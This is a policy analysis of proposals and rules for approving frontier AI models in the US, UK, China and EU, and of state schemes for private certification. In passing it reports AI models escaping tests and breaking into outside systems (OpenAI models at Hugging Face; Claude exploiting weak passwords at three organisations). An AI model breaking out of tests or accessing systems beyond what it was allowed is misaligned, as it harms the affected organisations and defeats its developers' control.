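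How much this protects a developer depends on how closely the judge examines the evidence. Judges are rarely experts on AI and often defer to the government on national security. An evaluator's report might help, because it would give the judge an opinion from someone other than the department and the company.

Without the bar on other agencies, a government that expected to lose in court could evade its promise by restricting the model under another law, much as the Commerce Department used export controls in June. The bar would also have to cover the department's own export powers. Baker Botts reads the draft as allowing only the department to act, and only by asking the judge.

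This bar is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act because it does not depend on why an agency wants to suspend the model. That makes the promise stronger but also riskier. If a model were about to cause $900 million in damage, nobody in the federal government could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order either, but other agencies could still use their own powers.

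Critics can reasonably argue that the standard is too high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials might still be able to use the power, since they would have to show a threat, not a completed disaster. An agent that breaks out of a test and does little damage might reveal a danger large enough to meet the standard. The requirement that the risk be imminent is the more serious problem. Long before there was any sign of a particular attack, tests might show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. By the time an attack was imminent, suspending the model might not prevent it.

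Requiring a judge's permission first is also hard to defend for the dangers the draft covers, because a delay during a cyberattack or an escape could kill people, while a mistaken suspension loses the developer sales. It would be better to let the Secretary act at once and have a judge review the order within days. The FRONTIER Act instead prevents judicial review for up to 45 days, and Anthropic's draft requires the government to wait for a judge's permission before it acts.

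Others object to a company writing the law that would govern it. A month before the draft became public, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Senate leaders in a letter to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Anthropic had lost its best models for nearly three weeks and would benefit directly from the bar on other agencies. It also had enough influence that disagreements with it put an agreement between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.

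The FRONTIER Act also contains the $1 billion and 50-person figures, which did not originate with Anthropic, and Baker Botts traces the draft's language to California's AI laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Since the figures are the same, any weakness must lie elsewhere, and the most obvious candidate is the need for a judge's permission.

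The draft may promise developers more than they need. Anthropic and its largest competitors kept releasing models after June without such a promise. The draft would also offer the same protection to a developer that had barely tested its model and to one with an excellent safety case, so the promise gives developers no reason to produce better evidence.

### A federal agency or an industry-funded body

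Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a stronger regulator in June, a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration with the legal power to block unsafe models. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed a private standards body. According to TechCentral, it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers under government oversight.

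AI companies would fund the body Hassabis proposed, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, for cyber, biological and deception risks. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Review would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan.

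The later stage of Hassabis's plan is approval regulation, even though the standards body sounds less demanding than a federal agency. Amodei's agency could stop an unsafe model, but that power alone would not require a developer to wait for approval.

The two regulators would also have different reasons to stand by their decisions. Blackmon and Zeckhauser's utility regulators kept their promises mainly because they needed companies to keep investing. A body that depends on developers' fees would similarly need their cooperation, so it would be slow to withdraw a clearance without good cause, and might be slow even with good cause. A federal agency would depend less on the companies and more on the president, whose officials had just used export controls against a company they were in a dispute with.

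Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He said international standards bodies in banking and anti-money laundering worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. The centre-left think tank Third Way similarly argues in *Check Before Launch* that a developer can leave a voluntary framework at any time. It adds that decisions based on officials' relationships with companies look political even when they are not, and that a clearance is valuable to customers only if someone has actually judged the evidence.

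Hassabis's body would have developers fix flaws found after release through an agreed process, which would have been calmer than the sudden Friday-night directive in the Fable episode. But a private body cannot bind the Commerce Department. Its clearance would protect developers much more if Congress also passed a clause like section 8(l), which would stop officials from imposing the same kind of restriction by another route.

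### The plans of November

After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside verification and incident reporting. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would make federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

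Allowing states to add stricter rules weakens the bill's promise to developers. Section 8(l) binds only federal officials, so a state can change what a developer must do after the developer has paid to meet the federal rules. Allowing stricter state rules also protects the public against a federal regulator that requires too little. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had asked for federal rules to be a minimum of this kind.

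*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a bipartisan SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

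On 30 November Amodei published an outline that went well beyond Anthropic's October proposal. Developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, and the government could block models that independent tests showed to be unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

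Amodei also proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. This comes close to approval regulation, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the thresholds have been met. His outline would catch dangers earlier than the October draft, which lets the government act only when disaster is imminent. Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

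*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another American plan, would have government laboratories and defence, intelligence and health agencies write these thresholds. Within six months they would publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners stationed at the companies would check the safeguards while developers built the models. Developers could read the scale before they invested, which neither the FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks nor the White House's confidential framework allows. But researchers have not yet agreed on such thresholds, and six months is very little time for officials to do so.

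### The British committee's report

Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it is not a regulator, and no law obliges developers to deal with it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the cross-party House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

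The committee identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Several concern things an approval regime would need. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, so a regulator would have no acceptance criteria. Officials have no legal right to examine a model, nobody has to verify developers' claims independently, and developers need not produce evidence of safety before release. The government also has no power designed specifically for frontier AI that would let it restrict or halt deployment.

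Filling all these gaps might still not create approval regulation. A law could require a developer to hand over its evidence, then let it release the model unless officials intervened. If they did not, the developer would again have no decision to rely on. The committee did insist that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, which rules out leaving those decisions to a body like the one Hassabis proposed.

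The committee treated the irreversible release of models as a separate gap. It was particularly concerned about Chinese developers' open models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once anyone can download them. A regulator can hardly undo such a release, so it has good reason to demand stronger evidence beforehand.

A British rule would have limited reach, however. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could keep an unapproved model out of British products but could not stop a foreign company from publishing the weights elsewhere. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure one.

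The report leans towards leaving the regulator free to decide how long a clearance should last. It calls for more flexible regulation that can keep pace with the technology, and for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Like the American senators' duty of care, that duty could leave a developer liable for a model that officials had examined and allowed. If Parliament wanted developers to invest heavily in evidence before release, it would have to decide how far that evidence protects them afterwards.

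British governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so an answer to this one would be due in mid-January 2027.

### Approval, promises and the prospects for a law

Only the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan clearly requires approval before release. Amodei's November thresholds and the British committee's call for evidence could each become an approval requirement, depending on who judges the results. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft rely on a power to block, while the Kill Switch Act lets officials order a shutdown after something goes wrong.

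None of these proposals includes a promise to stand by a clearance. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft do restrict when and how the government may stop any model, cleared or not. That is useful to a developer worried about arbitrary officials, but much less useful to one deciding whether to spend another $100 million on safeguards, since the extra spending would bring no additional protection. An approval regime could combine these restrictions with a promise to stand by approvals. A developer that met published criteria would keep its approval unless officials proved to a judge that new evidence had revealed a specified danger.

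The American bills were all still at an early stage in December. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July, the Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, and the bills to ban superintelligence were also in committee. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before then.

Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. More than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

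Even so, Democrats could not pass a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and further short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". President Trump's June order also ruled out compulsory licensing. A power to block models, with limits on its use, therefore has a better chance of becoming law before 2029 than a requirement for approval, because the administration has rejected licensing but has shown that it wants to be able to stop a model.

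## Rules in force in China and the European Union

China and the European Union already require companies to assess the safety of some AI before the public can use it. In China, companies in practice wait for the regulator's agreement before launching a chatbot, but the tests mostly cover what the chatbot may say. The EU's rules cover much more serious dangers and let developers decide whether to release their models.

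### Registration in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* date from July 2023. They apply to companies offering services that generate text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Research is exempt, and so are business applications that do not serve the public directly. A company can therefore train a powerful model and deploy it internally without registering it.

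The provider of a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. An April 2023 draft, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required every provider to submit an assessment before serving the public. The final text is narrower, but it still covers a chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about politics.

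The final text does not require providers to wait for an answer, but in practice they do. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the authorities cleared it. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services and counted 302 at the end of 2024.

Registration thus works much like permission to launch, although the law does not call it a licence. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, an agency that withdraws a valid licence because circumstances have changed must compensate the holder for its losses. To get compensation, a provider whose registration was withdrawn for that reason would first have to convince a court that the registration was a licence.

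### What the Chinese tests measure

Providers can read the test criteria before they spend money on meeting them. A February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, set out how to assess a service. The national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting registration, so an applicant has good reason to follow it.

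The provider writes three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out unacceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

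The 2024 document already had the same bank sizes and pass marks. For the first bank, people check one sample of answers and software checks another, and the model has to reach 90% in both.

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism, and spreading pornography or false information. Another nine are kinds of discrimination, and 12 are commercial offences or violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

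The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model is allowed to refuse hardly any of them. A provider therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything political, and has to teach it to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The pass marks apply to averages, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness. The first bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000, a model that gave an unacceptable answer to every question about three of these risks, and to no others, would still score about 92.5%. The second bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks, out of 500, so a model that never refused questions about one of them could still refuse 96% overall.

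Providers also have to check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96% must be acceptable. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. A provider that reused those questions in the final test would learn little from a high score, a problem common to fixed tests.

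None of the question banks measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or evade its developer's control. The list of risks mentions terrorism and national security, but the test covers only the content of answers, not what the model can do when it acts on its own. The standard also requires providers to look for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit) and to keep training computers separate from those that serve users. Even so, a model could pass every test in the table and still break into a company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

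These tests might still be the right ones for the Chinese government's purposes, because they are cheap and a company can tell whether it has passed them. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard, which makes unworkable demands less likely but also gave the companies a chance to keep the tests easy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

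### How a registered service can be stopped

A provider must reassess its model after an important update. The standard lets it do this in-house if it keeps a record. This makes frequent updates practical, but the model in use may gradually become very different from the one the regulator saw.

The Measures let officials inspect services and let users complain about them. If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also act against foreign services that break the rules.

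The numbers in the standard give providers less certainty than they seem to. Providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it at least weekly, and they must update their question banks at least monthly. One of the 31 risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a new prohibition automatically becomes part of the test. The pass mark can stay at 90% for years while the government changes which answers count as passes. A provider would find it hard to argue that officials had broken a promise, since the published figure would be the same.

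### The European duties and the model report

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

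Most of these developers have signed the voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

For each model, signatories send a report resembling a safety case to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. The developer must describe the model and its tests, explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A regulator could use those conditions as grounds for reopening an approval, and the developer would have little basis for calling them unexpected because it wrote them.

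The AI Office does not approve the report or the model. The developer has to submit the report by the time it releases the model, but can release it without waiting for a reply. If the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, it can finish the full report up to 15 business days after the release, so users may have the model before the regulator has the full evidence. The developer has to update the report if its reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

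Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, suggested in October 2026 that companies might call their systems dangerous as marketing, but that a company that considered its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The EU requires prior approval for some AI systems built for specific uses, but not for the general-purpose models that many different uses depend on. In July 2026 it amended the AI Act to make the AI Office responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before release, if the same company developed the system and its model. The check applies only where the Act already requires an outside assessment, as it does for some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. Independent testing organisations carry out the check on the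 Commission's behalf, and the company pays for it.

### The Commission's power to stop a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it can first demand documents, then test the model directly or through independent experts, and finally order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

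These powers go beyond requiring reports. The Commission can take a model off the market if the developer has broken the Act or if the model poses a serious systemic risk, so a developer that follows the rules can still face a recall.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, added procedures for testing models and imposing fines. European Commission officials can ask for a model's weights and for the same access as the developer's own employees, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must disclose its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

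The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find, on a first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. This second condition gives careful developers only limited protection, because the Act requires them to assess and reduce risks but does not say exactly how. If an unexpected danger appears, officials may infer that the developer's assessment was inadequate.

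The article on emergency orders sets no limit on how long they last, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days. A developer could challenge a European order in court, and might argue that regulations meant to set procedures cannot create such a strong power.

### Closing and reopening a case

When the Commission has raised concerns about a model, the developer can offer to take particular precautions. The Commission can make the offer legally binding on the developer and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often end investigations by agreeing to change their behaviour. This declaration is the closest thing in the European rules to a promise by the regulator, but a developer can get one only after the Commission has raised concerns.

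The new procedures also tell developers when the Commission may reopen proceedings that it has closed without a fine. It may do so if:

- the developer's precautions do not work, or it breaks its commitments;
- the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model change significantly.

These grounds are sensible, but the regulation introduces them with the word "including", so the Commission can reopen a case for other reasons too. A complete list would be much closer to a binding commitment, because a developer that tells the truth and keeps its promises would then face a second investigation only if its precautions failed or the danger changed.

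The firmest protection is a time limit on fines. The Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose one. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The regulation sets no time limit on ordering a recall.

### The first investigations

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

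In October the Commission questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about three other incidents. During cybersecurity tests, an Anthropic partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the internet, and the model broke into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Both had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

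On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined a developer under these powers.

The two companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and the incidents occurred during tests. A Commission official said that the Act does not cover the testing itself but applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. This reading is reasonable if the purpose is to protect the public, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it would make it harder for developers to know their duties in advance, because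 whether the Act applied would depend on how a test turned out.

### What following the code or a standard gains a developer

Both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so their cases will show how much it protects a developer. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while others can expect more requests for information and have to provide more detail. Meta, the best-known developer that refused to sign, therefore faces closer scrutiny. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing makes supervision less burdensome, but the Commission can still investigate a signatory or recall its model.

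A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it has met the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers can rely on the code to show compliance until a standard for their models is available, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

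The presumption is a limited safe harbour. The Commission can still prove that a developer broke the Act, or address a serious risk that the standard's writers did not foresee. It can also remove a defective standard's reference from the Official Journal, which ends the presumption for developers that rely on that standard.

The code's protection is easier to weaken. The 2024 Act let the Commission formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU. The July 2026 amendment removed that option. The Commission must now assess whether codes are adequate, publish its conclusion and monitor the codes regularly. The Commission can therefore reconsider its assessment without revoking a formal approval.

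The code's requirements also rise over time. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A developer that meets the code in January may therefore fall short by December because other companies have found better methods, even if its model and the code's text have not changed.

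### The two regimes compared

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | In practice, the Cyberspace Administration | Nobody; the developer decides on release |
| Against what criteria? | Published pass marks, with changing question banks | Broad duties in the Act and the developer's own limits on risk |
| On what evidence? | The provider's tests, open to official inspection | The developer's tests and report, which the Commission can check with its own tests |
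| What can stop the product later? | A breach of the rules, including new bans on content | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
| Who bears the cost? | The provider, unless a court treats registration as a licence | The developer, unless it proves that the Commission seriously broke the law |

The regimes reward different kinds of investment. A Chinese provider that meets the pass marks gets access to the market, but gains little in the registration process by exceeding them. A European developer gets no decision in return for good evidence, though the evidence may help it years later if the Commission investigates whether its risk assessment was adequate.

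Neither regulator has bound itself to leave a product alone, but each has reasons for restraint. The Commission needs developers to keep signing a voluntary code, and fewer would sign if it treated signatories no better than other developers. It is also under pressure from President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. That pressure may protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it may equally discourage the Commission from acting against a dangerous American model. Chinese officials want their country's AI companies to succeed, and suspending a popular service would hurt the company that runs it.

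The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers often. According to Christoph, the unit that supervises the most advanced models is small, and few independent experts are qualified to test them. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the July 2026 amendment, the EU promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to its ordinary budget process.

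## Private certification with protection in court

A government that lacks the staff to assess AI models can license private organisations to do it. American states have considered several such schemes since 2025, and in most of them a developer that volunteers for certification gains some protection if someone later sues it for harm. This makes the scheme a kind of safe harbour, in which the state promises the developer certain treatment in its courts but does not promise to leave the model on the market.

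The strongest protection is an affirmative defence, under which the developer wins if it proves it held a certificate, even if it was careless. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. A rule that only lets the judge or jury consider the certificate along with the other evidence is weaker still.

Suppose a developer expects one lawsuit for $100 million, which it has a 40% chance of losing, and certification costs $5 million. A certificate that gave it a complete defence would save it $40 million on average. A certificate that served only as evidence would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of losing to below 35%, and the developer cannot know beforehand whether it will.

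### The case against a single licensing agency

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

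Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the government's handling of model releases in June 2026, opposes having a single agency license AI. He argues that AI's risks are too varied for one body, and that such an agency would concentrate power and attract political pressure.

The same model can give a teenager bad advice about self-harm, give a nurse the wrong dosage for a drug and help a criminal break into a bank's computers. An agency that approved the model as a whole would need experts on all of these, while private certifiers could specialise.

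The suspension of Anthropic's models supports the second point, since the officials who ordered it belonged to an administration that the company was already suing. An agency whose permission every developer needed would give such officials a more convenient way to act against a developer. Large companies that wanted to keep smaller ones out would also have an obvious reason to try to influence it. With several certifiers, a developer that gets an unreasonable answer from one can go to another.

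Ball now works at OpenAI, one of the companies such an agency would license, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law. The argument is still good, but private certification solves only part of the problem. A government official has to decide who may certify, and a politician who wants to hurt a developer can press that official to disqualify the developer's certifier. Specialists may also each approve their own part of a model while nobody considers how its dangers combine. For the gravest risks, such as biological weapons, some of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a government laboratory may be better able to judge them than any private firm.

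### California's SB 813

California state senator Jerry McNerney's bill began with the strongest form of protection. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, covers the March 2025 version, under which the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. A certifier would have audited developers before and after release to check that they took "heightened care" and followed best practice. It would have decided how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one, and it would have had to decertify any model that no longer met the requirements.

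If the model had a certificate when the injury happened, the developer had a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A developer that carelessly ignored a warning the day after certification would have kept this defence until the certifier found out and withdrew the certificate.

The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if its plan was misleading, it systematically departed from the plan, it lost its independence from the industry, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and certifiers were to audit their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become certifiers.

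The committee objected that liability makes people careful and compensates those they injure. Immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

By May 2025, McNerney had replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption would have added little protection, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence suit already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It would mainly have encouraged juries to take the certificate seriously. Later versions dropped the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

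On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which California's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No company has to hire one, and the agency must publish a statement that the state is not endorsing any AI system.

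If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026) says the exact meaning is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

The clause could also count against the developer, because it makes the audit relevant whatever the auditor found. An injured person could point to a fault that the auditor reported and the developer did not fix. American courts already generally let defendants show that they followed accepted safety practices, so a developer with a good audit may gain little from the clause.

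The final law does not provide for certifying models, so there is no certificate to expire or be revoked when a model changes. A court would presumably give little weight to an audit done before the developer retrained the model. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier, for instance for false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must also revise its criteria as technology and best practice change, with no guarantee for developers that relied on the old ones.

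Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria and procedures by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. He also asked for advice on stationing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. If California made such checks compulsory, developers would no longer be buying them for protection in court.

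### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's lawmakers also considered stronger protection than they enacted. A Senate amendment removed a "safe harbor program" from their main AI bill and added a pilot for private verification, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then replaced that pilot with a similar one, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers.

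Each private body that applies to be a verifier lists the harms it intends to guard against. For each risk, it proposes a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. A state official decides whether these criteria are good enough. The verifier then checks whether AI models follow best practice for preventing injury, property damage, violations of privacy and other harms.

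A developer can use its verification as evidence only if a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage and the case concerns a risk that the state approved the verifier to assess. A developer whose model is verified only for privacy therefore gains nothing in court, even though the pilot covers privacy. Developers cannot use verification as evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. The Act lets the judge or jury decide how much weight to give the evidence.

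The Act exempts developers from the whole rule, including the ban on using the evidence against the attorney general, if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. This is clumsy drafting. Read literally, it would give the worst developers more freedom to use the evidence than careful ones. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) takes the clause to mean that these developers cannot use the evidence, which is surely what lawmakers intended.

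Verifiers must have procedures for suspending and revoking verification. They must also reassess a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. The commissioner of consumer protection can remove a verifier if its process is ineffective or misleading, if it breaks the rules or if it is not independent. The commissioner can also remove a verifier if a model it verified has caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in its methods, or if its participation is no longer in the public interest.

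That last ground gives verifiers little security. It also creates uncertainty for developers deciding whether to pay for a verification, because the Act does not say whether they can still rely on it after the verifier has lost its approval.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. Few lawsuits over AI injuries are likely to reach a verdict by then, so the evaluation may show how many developers took part but not whether verification helped them in court.

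### Virginia's study

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have had the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license verifiers for particular risks and, where appropriate, particular markets. The verifiers would have assessed models and the applications that use them. The bill offered certified developers no protection from lawsuits, so certification would mainly have helped their reputation.

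Virginia's bill would have required a verifier to revoke its verification if the developer failed to meet its safety requirements, refused to cooperate with monitoring, broke its own governance policies or did not correct faults. The agency would have had to revoke a verifier's licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to assess. Unlike Connecticut, the bill did not require evidence of a flaw in the verifier's methods.

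Under Virginia's rule, a careful verifier could have lost its licence through bad luck. Suppose it approved 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing such harm in a year. The chance that at least one would do so is about 63%, so the verifier would probably lose its licence within a year unless the agency used its discretion to let it correct the problem. Verifiers would therefore have had a strong reason to approve few models and to dispute claims that a model they approved had caused harm.

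Lawmakers replaced the scheme with a study. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the amended bill, which passed 84–14 and 40–0. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November to report on whether a framework for verifiers was feasible and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

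### Who chooses and pays the certifier

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier that often refuses certificates will lose customers to more lenient competitors. Competition may therefore make certifiers less strict, even if it also keeps them up to date, as supporters expect. The FRONTIER Act in Congress has the same weakness.

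Connecticut's rules could make this worse, because each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. If the department approves five definitions, a developer can pick the easiest one to meet. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and certifiers only check whether AI systems meet them. This would limit the race to the bottom, but the state would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither Connecticut's Act nor Virginia's original bill does that.

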